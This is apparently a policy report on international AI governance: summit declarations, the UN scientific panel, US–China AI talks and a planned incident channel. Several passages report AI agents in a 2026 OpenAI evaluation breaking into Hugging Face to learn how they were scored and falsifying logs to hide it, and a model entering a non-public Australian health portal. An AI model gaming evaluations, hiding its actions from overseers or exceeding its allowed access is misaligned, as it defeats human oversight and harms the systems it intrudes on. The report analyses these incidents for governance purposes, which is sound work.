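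The International AI Safety Report was a more practical result of the summits. It surveys research on advanced AI and its risks, and is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, where the leaders wrote that they would use such assessments to guide their policies "where appropriate". The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. About 30 countries and international organisations backed the second edition, including Britain, China and the EU. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed to TIME.

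Backing the report is a modest commitment. Governments nominate people to an advisory panel, but the scientists who write the report decide what goes in, and a government that backs it can still disagree with its findings. Even so, China's support for a document about severe AI risks is informative, because China had not joined the Seoul statement on the same subject.

The UN General Assembly then set up two bodies through one resolution, which the UN says it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss what to do. But when the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries supported the list and the United States and Paraguay opposed it.

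By late 2026 the panel had been quite productive for a body that first met in March:

- On 1 July it released a preliminary report. The main warning in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards can't keep pace with what AI systems can do. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, added that science could not guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it improves, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).
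- On 21 September it published its first thematic brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that all three had now come together in a real system.

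The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Some members disliked the tone of the wider debate. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, who said that investing in fear was "not that helpful". Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. Governments that want a common view of the worst-case dangers therefore can't simply copy one from the scientists.

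The Dialogue has produced less. Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the two co-chairs published a summary in September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". The first two were AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks, and the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. The co-chairs also noted that views still differed on the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance.

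In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed six results for the first two Dialogues, including a global framework for evaluating frontier models. A co-chairs' summary falls some way short of that, but the second meeting is still to come, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs have the harder task of getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before a UN review in September 2027, as the Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains. If they succeed, the UN would have something closer to a worldwide statement of shared risk, although the priorities could be about access and training rather than risk.

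*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) describes the UN forum as advancing while China tries to build a competing set of institutions for AI governance.

### Are the statements cheap talk?

These statements are not binding, and joining them requires no sacrifice. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. A signature is evidence that a rival will act on the dangers of AI only if governments that intend to act are more likely to sign than governments that don't. The odds that the rival will act, given that it signed, equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities of signing. If nearly all governments sign regardless of their plans, the ratio is close to one and a signature provides almost no information.

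The New Delhi declaration looks a lot like that case. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed it, and it's hard to think of an AI policy they share. The UN panel's findings on existing rules suggest the same. The panel found more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, and according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), hardly anyone tests whether they work.

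But Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can be informative when the sender and receiver want partly the same thing, and that it becomes less informative as their interests diverge. The US and Chinese governments presumably both want to avoid an AI system that nobody can stop. Each would also benefit if the other slowed down, so each has some reason to treat the other's warnings as a tactic. A statement about loss of control should therefore carry some information between them, though less than it would between allies.

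The refusals in Paris also suggest that signing has some downside for a government, since the British government accepted some embarrassment in front of France, its neighbour and the summit's host, rather than sign. This seems to be evidence that governments read these texts before agreeing to them, though not that they change their behaviour afterwards.

Defenders of the statements argue that governments must agree on what the dangers are before they can build anything more useful, such as a hotline or a system for sharing information about incidents. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made a similar argument at the scientific panel's first meeting, where he hoped that its work would take decision-makers "from competing claims to shared facts" and then to workable solutions (UN, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).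 The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) points to climate change and biodiversity, where scientific assessments helped bring about collective action once they had both scientific credibility and political legitimacy.

This reply is fairly convincing for incident sharing. Two governments can't warn each other about a serious AI incident unless they roughly agree on what counts as one, and the participants in the 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley workshop never settled that question. The Seoul ministers' list would be a good start, since a model copying itself without permission is a recognisable event, but China has not endorsed it. China and the United States have both endorsed the vaguer Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control". The UN panel of experts has since defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain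 or stop an autonomous AI system. Governments could adopt that definition but have not yet done so.

The argument is weaker for hotlines. The Washington–Moscow line followed a crisis that had frightened both governments, and neither needed a declaration to know that nuclear war was dangerous. The American and Soviet navies likewise already knew that collisions were dangerous. UNODA's view that the parties to a confidence-building measure needn't share an assessment of the threat fits these cases better than the idea of a precondition does. Two governments need a common worry and a few common definitions. A summit declaration could save them some time, but they can also write the definitions into the hotline agreement itself.

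### Did signing predict anything?

If the statements had an effect, the governments that signed them should have gone on to take steps that other governments didn't. Only a handful of cases can be checked, and the evidence from them conflicts.

Governments mostly kept their promises to meet and to study. The Bletchley governments had said they would meet again in 2024, and most did, in Seoul. They had wanted a common scientific basis, and the International AI Safety Report supplied one. The Paris signatories reaffirmed a commitment from a September 2024 UN agreement to start the UN panel and the Dialogue, and both now exist.

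Governments have a poorer record on promises that came closer to restricting what companies may build. The Seoul ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready to consider before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and doesn't mention the plan, though some governments may have continued the work on their own.

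Seoul did have one clear success. In the annex to their declaration, the leaders said they aimed to build an international network for the science of AI safety. They also listed steps it might take, such as monitoring safety incidents and exchanging evaluations and datasets, which resemble items in the 2023 workshop's catalog. Six months later, ten members launched a network of AI safety institutes. Nine of them had joined the leaders' declaration, and the tenth, Kenya, had joined the ministers' statement. Signing predicted membership very well, but the two probably had the same cause, since the leaders who signed were already planning the network.

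The most important case is the United States and China. Both joined the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and their officials held a first formal meeting on AI in May 2024. That sequence is consistent with agreement on the dangers coming first, but the later record is not. China did not join the Seoul texts, and the United States did not join the Paris one. The next declaration they both endorsed, in New Delhi, did not mention any dangers. Neither was among the countries behind the Finnish–Norwegian appeal of 21 September 2026, yet four days later the US government announced an incident channel with China. A forecast based on signatures would have pointed to the Nordic countries as the ones to set up a warning line.

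Britain, a smaller counterexample, refused to sign in Paris but kept its institute for testing advanced models, which does more about severe risks than most of the Paris signatories do. A signature on a general text predicts very little about what a government will do. Signing a specific plan predicts somewhat more, mostly because the governments involved have already decided to carry it out.

### Grading the measure

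Shared-risk statements are graded "stated". The United States and China agreed to one in November 2023, and no later summit text renews what they agreed then about catastrophic harm. A group made up largely of US partners issued the most precise statement in May 2024. The New Delhi declaration doesn't count towards the grade, even though 89 countries backed it, because it doesn't name a danger.

Other rivals have done less. Russia joined only the New Delhi text, so it has never agreed with the United States at any of these summits that advanced AI is dangerous. India joined the Bletchley, Seoul ministers', Paris and New Delhi texts, and Pakistan joined none of the five. The UN panel and the Global Dialogue both count as "set up" because each has met and published something.

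## Government talks between the United States and China

Two weeks after the United States and China joined the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, their presidents agreed that officials from the two countries should talk about the dangers of advanced AI. In the three years since, the public record shows only one meeting between the two governments on AI alone, although regular talks look like one of the easier measures in the catalogs. Since 2026, the officials who negotiate tariffs have been mainly responsible for the subject.

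| Date | What happened | Grade from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Presidents Biden and Xi agree in Woodside, California, to hold government talks on AI | Stated |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Set up |
| January 2025 | Trump returns to office, and a planned second meeting never reaches the agenda | Discussed |
| 14–19 May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and both governments say that AI talks will start | Stated |
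| 20 September 2026 | Trade negotiators discuss AI in New York | Stated |
| 25 September 2026 | The White House announces a dialogue whose next meeting is due by November | Stated |
| 10 November 2026 | The US Treasury secretary describes what he expects the dialogue to cover | Stated |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | Stated |

### One meeting in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. Afterwards, the White House reported that the two leaders wanted to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, and China listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. The two accounts match, which is enough to classify the dialogue as "stated". According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about having a line between Washington and Beijing for AI emergencies.

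Both governments sent officials to Geneva at a level that can explain a policy but rarely change it. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American delegation. Daniel Remler, who led the State Department's work on AI policy, also took part. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science ministry and other agencies that deal with technology.

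The governments issued separate readouts and no joint text. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry also called the exchange constructive, but it objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology. Neither government gave a date for a second meeting.

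Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomier account in May 2026. They said a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the American rules that keep the most advanced chips out of China. The newspaper didn't say which delegation the four belonged to, but its story describes American hopes and disappointment, so the account is probably the American side's recollection, two years later. It fits the Chinese readout, which also included a complaint about restrictions.

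Former American officials disagree about what the Chinese reaction meant. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Chinese officials found loss of control a bit abstract because their companies were concentrating on applications. Remler doubts that China was as uninterested in the most advanced systems as it claimed. If Sullivan is right, evidence of real accidents might make later talks easier, but if Remler is right, some of the indifference was a negotiating position that evidence alone wouldn't change.

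The Geneva talks count as "set up" because each government had chosen people to lead them and the delegations had met. They do not count as "used" because the two sides mostly wanted to discuss different things.

No second meeting followed. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) dates the break to the start of Trump's second term, when a scheduled second round never reached the agenda. But Biden's officials didn't hold one in their eight months after Geneva either, although the two presidents did reach an understanding on nuclear weapons in Lima that November. Sullivan says he told the incoming team that they should continue the dialogue, but that they weren't particularly interested.

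Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. AI was on a list of areas with good prospects for cooperation, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). This evidence supports a rating of "discussed" at most. The commitment the two governments had made at Woodside depended heavily on who was US president.

### What the Beijing summit settled

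By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, both governments were considering official talks again, partly because Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, had alarmed them. Fudan University cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the governments had narrowed the possible topics to three risks:

- An advanced model might fail unexpectedly or escape control.
- Autonomous weapons might behave in ways that their operators did not intend.
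- Terrorists or criminals might use freely available models for large attacks.

Little of this appeared in the summit's official papers. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) lists the contents of the White House fact sheet of 17 May, including 200 Boeing aircraft for Chinese airlines, at least $17 billion a year in Chinese farm purchases and a new Board of Trade. AI is not on that list, or on Harding's list of the points that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, made in a briefing on 15 May.

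The news about AI came out less formally. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC during the summit that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He described a protocol for best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On his way home, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. On 19 May, in reply to questions, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI".

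China's confirmation was firmer than anything in the White House fact sheet as Harding summarises it. Bessent, in his interview, and the ministry both said publicly that the governments would hold talks, so the grade returns to "stated". They described the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent wanted to stop criminals and terrorists from getting models, while the ministry spoke more broadly of promoting AI's development and governance. The ministry's word "launch" is also a little odd, because the two governments had already met in Geneva. Fudan University calls the agreement a resumption.

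### New York and Washington

The next exchange on the public record came four months later, on 20 September, when He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, published in China Daily. Despite its headline, it covers trade consultations and mentions AI only in the closing sentence, which says that the teams also held dialogues on the subject.

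Bessent called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful", according to the headline of CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he had concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirm that AI came up, but only the American account indicates what they discussed.

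Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and late on 25 September the White House published its list of results. The two countries would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next meeting by November, and open a channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title doesn't limit the talks to hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. Berkowitz reports that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to use the term.

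Chinese texts kept the usual word for artificial intelligence. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026) describes the agreement as one for a "China–US AI dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next session in November. Apart from the name, this closely matches the American terms.

At a press conference on 28 September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether a two-country dialogue marked a shift towards the American model of AI governance. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated the position China had taken in Geneva, that the UN should be the main channel, and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States as well (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). This position allows talks between the two governments, but it suggests that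 China won't treat what they agree as rules for other countries.

"Stated" seems a better grade for the dialogue than "set up", though this is a close call. The phrase "next meeting" implies an earlier one, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report on the start of the dialogue, counts the September talks in New York as the first round, chaired by He and Bessent. If so, "set up" might already be justified. But those talks were mainly about trade and came before the dialogue was announced, and neither government has published a working procedure for it. A single session devoted to AI would be enough to raise the grade.

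### Shenzhen and the missing session

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he wanted the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is close to the standard definition of confidence-building. He said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

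At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, technology and other fields, and for careful handling of differences, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). The article attributes the detailed plans for AI to Bessent alone, so they count only as an American proposal.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, although no written statement from the meeting says so. Neither Reuters' nor Bloomberg's report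 of the interview mentions any exchange on testing models.

Trump's position on regulation was unclear that week. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. But Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which carries Bloomberg's report. He may have meant national rules in one case and international ones in the other.

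The separate session promised by November was set for the 27th, according to UDN, which reported that the two teams had been working out the agenda and the list of participants. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, Caixin still described the session as due that month. **As of early December 2026, no public record that it took place has turned up.** The Shenzhen summit shouldn't be counted as this session, because both outlets placed the session after the summit.

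The silence is some evidence that the session didn't happen, because other US–China meetings that month did become public:

- Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).
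- The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry made this public six days later, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
- The board's working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. The commerce ministry announced it the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

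The evidence isn't conclusive. If news of a session on 27 November took six days to come out, as it did for the Board of Trade, it would not have appeared until around 3 December. UDN is also the only source for that date, so the governments may have planned the session for a different day or postponed it until closer to the presidents' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The two accounts side by side

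The two governments agree on the basic plan for the 2026 dialogue and describe its setting differently.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue, or "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" |
| Agenda in September | Risks and benefits, with a channel for incidents | Risks and benefits, with a channel for incidents |
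| Emphasis in November | Testing before release, human judgement, warnings of serious incidents | Safety risks and human control |
| Level | Cabinet secretary | Vice-premier |
| Who leads | The Treasury, under Bessent | He Lifeng, who leads the trade talks; the foreign ministry answers questions about the dialogue in public |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Place in wider AI governance | Trump opposes "globalist regulation" | The UN remains the main channel |

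The difference over the name is mostly harmless, but the bottom row matters more because a shared procedure for testing models could become an international standard. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its best practices and values into AI models and then spread them around the world. The Chinese government wants the UN to set the rules, so it has a reason to keep any joint work on testing informal.

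### Putting trade negotiators in charge

Diplomats and science officials conducted the Geneva talks, while trade teams have prepared the 2026 dialogue. Fudan University attributes the change mainly to convenience, because many rounds of tariff talks had given the trade teams the most frequent and stable contact between the two governments. Another reason is that David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, left that post in March 2026, and Bessent became the main American voice on AI talks with China. Bloomberg describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China.

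The clearest gain is the negotiators' higher rank. A vice-premier and a Treasury secretary can make promises that the heads of delegation in Geneva couldn't, and both have regular access to their presidents. The Treasury also has its own reason to care about misuse, because one of the fears behind Bessent's proposed protocol was that criminals would use advanced models to disrupt the financial system.

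Export controls are likely to come up whoever leads the talks. In Geneva, American officials came to discuss safety, but the discussion turned to chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. Bloomberg reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. China's negotiators are now dealing with an official, Treasury Secretary Bessent, who has real influence over the controls they most want to change.

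That influence is also the main argument against the arrangement. If the same people negotiate chips and safety, either government can demand concessions on one in exchange for progress on the other. Fudan University already calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' "sincerity" in the AI dialogue. The Los Angeles Times describes an American worry that China will plead weakness in AI and win concessions. Brookings had proposed an exchange without bargaining, and a trade negotiation is nearly the opposite.

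Tariff negotiators can agree that governments should compare ways of testing models, but they also lack the expertise to do the comparing. The American government's testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Bessent had publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. Autonomous weapons, one of the topics under consideration in May, are even further from the Treasury's expertise. The two armed forces have their own working groups, but The Korea Times' account of their November meetings mentions unsafe encounters, not AI.

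Easier topics can also displace AI in the talks. When He Lifeng spoke to Bessent and Greer on 6 November, three weeks before the supposed session, Greer's office emphasised farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade is simpler to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both governments may want to start with something easy. Chen suggests this could build trust for harder subjects, but it could also delay them indefinitely.

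Trade disputes haven't ended the contact so far. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the chip rule of 16 November, but Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety three days later. A bigger dispute may be coming. Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026) reports that Washington was preparing new tariffs within a week of the Shenzhen meeting, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the same officials will have to handle the tariff dispute and keep the AI talks going.

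On balance, the trade channel seems better suited to starting AI talks than to running them. In the agricultural talks, a high-level board met first and a specialist group met ten days later. The AI dialogue could use the same structure, with Bessent and He deciding what their governments will exchange and people who test AI models carrying out the exchange. Neither government has announced a specialist group for AI.

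## A US–China warning line for AI incidents

The most concrete promise from the 2026 US–China talks is an incident channel, an agreed line for each government to warn the other of a serious event involving an AI system. It combines two measures that the 2023 workshop listed separately, the crisis hotline and incident sharing. The promise, made in September 2026, is one sentence long, and by early December there was no public sign that the channel was working.

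### The wording

In its fact sheet of 25 September, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, the White House wrote that the two countries "also agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's name for AI. In the same passage, the White House wrote that the countries had "established" their AI dialogue, but even this American account doesn't present the channel as already existing.

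China's foreign ministry said in almost the same words that the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In Caixin's Chinese wording, the channel is for "AI-related incidents", which might also include the theft of a model.

AFP soon called the channel an AI crisis hotline, while CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) called it a "safety channel" in its headline. The word "hotline" had some official basis, since Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) had reported a few days before the summit that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing plans for an emergency line and a shared understanding of risks such as runaway agents. But a hotline must be staffed at both ends at all hours, which a "communication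 channel" such as a pair of email addresses would not require.

The promise is also less formal than the signed agreements behind the 1963 hotline and the 1972 naval rules. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, a post for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The fact sheet the White House published a few hours later lists results but is not an agreement with definitions and procedures.

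Bessent gave the fullest description on 10 November. He said each government would be able to alert the other quickly and directly when one of its own models was involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Under that description, the country whose model was involved is responsible for warning the other. His description doesn't clearly cover questions from the other country, which were the main purpose of a hotline in the workshop's proposal.

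Chinese officials have added little. A reporter asked the foreign ministry about the dialogue on 28 September and mentioned the incident channel, but the spokesperson's answer, as reported by Sputnik, did not mention it.

### How a warning would travel

A warning has to pass through at least six steps, and the governments have published very little about any of them.

| Step | What is public | What is missing |
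|---|---|---|
| A company detects the incident | OpenAI traced two cases to its own systems in 2026 | What companies have to monitor |
| The company tells its government | Some domestic laws require reports | Which office would pass a report to the channel |
| The government decides whether to warn | Bessent's word "serious" | A definition, a threshold and the name of whoever decides |
| The government sends a message | Bessent's promise that it would be swift | Staff, equipment, a deadline, contents and protection for secrets |
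| The other government replies | Nothing | Whether it must answer, and how soon |
| The two governments follow up | A dialogue that could discuss past cases | Any duty to investigate or report back |

**Detection** depends on what companies can see. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check the records of what the model did. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download, as several leading Chinese developers do, usually can't see how people use it. The Chinese government might therefore not know that a Chinese model was behind an attack, even if it intended to warn Washington. Records can also be unreliable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

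The warning line can't work unless AI companies report incidents to their own governments. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. A reporting law isn't enough by itself, because the reports must also reach the officials who would warn the other country. California's law, for example, sends companies' reports to a state emergency office, which has no diplomatic role with China.

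**The threshold** is the hardest part to settle, and the problem was familiar. The 2023 workshop had left open what counts as an AI incident. Three years later Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked AFP almost the same question about the US–China channel. He wondered whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The experts who spoke to VOA suggested quite different answers:

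- Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage. His example was a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked it by accident.
- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should quickly reach both leaders.

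The OECD, whose members include the United States but not China, published a definition of an AI incident in May 2024. It covers events in which an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. This works for keeping statistics but is too broad for a warning line, since a biased hiring program would count. The definition also classes an event that could have caused harm but didn't as a "hazard" rather than an incident, yet a government may want an explanation for just such a near miss inside a rival's computer network.

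With a low threshold, officials would get many messages about minor faults and might stop reading them carefully. If the threshold were high, they would use the channel only for disasters, which the other government would probably have noticed already. Triolo's trigger seems closer to the right level, because the channel is meant to keep governments from mistaking an intrusion for espionage, and that can happen long before the intrusion does any damage.

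Each government needs an office to send and receive warnings, but neither has named one. Triolo expected some technical staff to work on this full time, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The American side has at least two candidates: the Treasury, which leads the talks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. The Treasury has better access to the president, but the Center would be much better at working out what a model had done.

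Each government also has to consider what a message might reveal. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a network could help others repeat the attack, and it might show how capable an unreleased model is. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how it protected sensitive information. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. A first message could probably give just the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the agent is still running and how to block it, leaving the cause for later.

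A government may not believe the reply it gets over the line. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. According to AFP, he saw no clear way for either government to convince the other that the intrusion wasn't deliberate. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the claim alone is weak evidence. It becomes more believable if the sender stops the model, shares details that help the victim remove it, or gives the warning before the victim has noticed anything, since a spy agency rarely reports its own successful break-in.

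Warnings are most believable when they concern incidents nobody else has noticed, but governments have the least reason to send those. Suppose *p* is the chance that the other side discovers the incident and misreads it, *D* is the damage that would follow, and *c* is what the sender gives up by disclosing it. A self-interested sender should warn when *p* × *D* is greater than *c*. For an unnoticed incident, *p* may look small, so silence is tempting. A clear rule agreed in advance could help, because staying silent would then also break a promise, but this would matter only if the other side eventually found out.

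The US and Soviet navies met every year to review their incidents at sea, and the US–China AI dialogue could do the same for AI incidents. Such follow-up would be useful even if the first few messages were clumsy. Experts told VOA that an initial exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would show that the governments were serious about keeping the channel open. That would be a modest start, but it could also settle which incidents warrant a warning, since officials would probably find it easier to agree on particular past cases than to write a general rule.

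### Two test cases from 2026

Both cases happened before the governments announced the channel, so neither counts as a failure of it. They show what kind of event the channel would have to handle and how quickly.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and counted about 1,200 agents, roughly 700 of which joined the attack. It concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

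The earlier incident took place in Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government health-data portal. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the access occurred during internal training and evaluation, and that it had no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the incident.

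Whether either case would have led Washington to warn Beijing depends on the threshold.

| Possible test | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a website in either country without permission (Triolo) | Yes | No, because the portal is Australian |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | No |
| An accident or unexpected behaviour in AI research (Sisson's first category) | Yes | Yes |
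| A "serious" incident with the sender's own model (Bessent) | Unclear | Unclear |

Sisson offered her categories to sort incidents, not to decide when to warn, so her row is the most generous reading of them. Triolo's trigger would have required the United States to tell China that one American company's agents had broken into another American company. That sounds excessive, but China might have had some interest in knowing, because Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face and a group of agents that could break in there could presumably break in elsewhere.

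American officials could not have learned from OpenAI before 20 July that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face attack, because the company didn't know until then. Even if OpenAI had told them within the hour, a message to Beijing would have gone out a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. The message could still have explained the event, but it would have been too late to serve as a warning.

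In the Medicare case, the company explained the intrusion directly to the Australian government, which had a right to an explanation. Australia is a close American ally and was unlikely to mistake the intrusion for an attack by the United States. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese health ministry, Chinese investigators could have found an American system in their network in early July, and American officials would truthfully have denied knowing about it. The officials would then have had to correct themselves in August, and the correction would probably have looked like a cover story.

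In both cases, most of the delay came before any government could have acted. A faster line between Washington and Beijing wouldn't have helped much unless OpenAI had found out sooner. The cases also suggest that questions matter at least as much as notifications, because the victim may well notice an incident first. The victim's government would then have to ask the other government, which would need to know which companies to contact and get an answer within hours. Bessent's description of the line doesn't cover how this would work.

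### The unanswered call of February 2023

A channel can have good procedures and still fail because one side doesn't answer. In the best-documented recent case, Chinese defence minister Wei Fenghe refused a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin during the balloon crisis. The Pentagon said it requested the call immediately after an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February 2023. China's defence ministry later said it had refused because the United States had used force and so had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

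Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, made a similar complaint in 2021. He said an existing hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room the couple of times Americans had used it. Campbell represented one side, but his remark suggests that the 2023 refusal reflected more than one minister's mood.

An AI warning would be more likely to get an answer than Austin's call was. Austin called just after the United States had destroyed a Chinese aircraft, and taking the call might have looked like accepting that. A caller who says "our system is in your network, and here is how to block it" is offering information the other side needs. A technical duty officer can also accept a written message without a minister deciding whether the atmosphere is right, which is a good reason to have the dedicated staff Triolo recommends.

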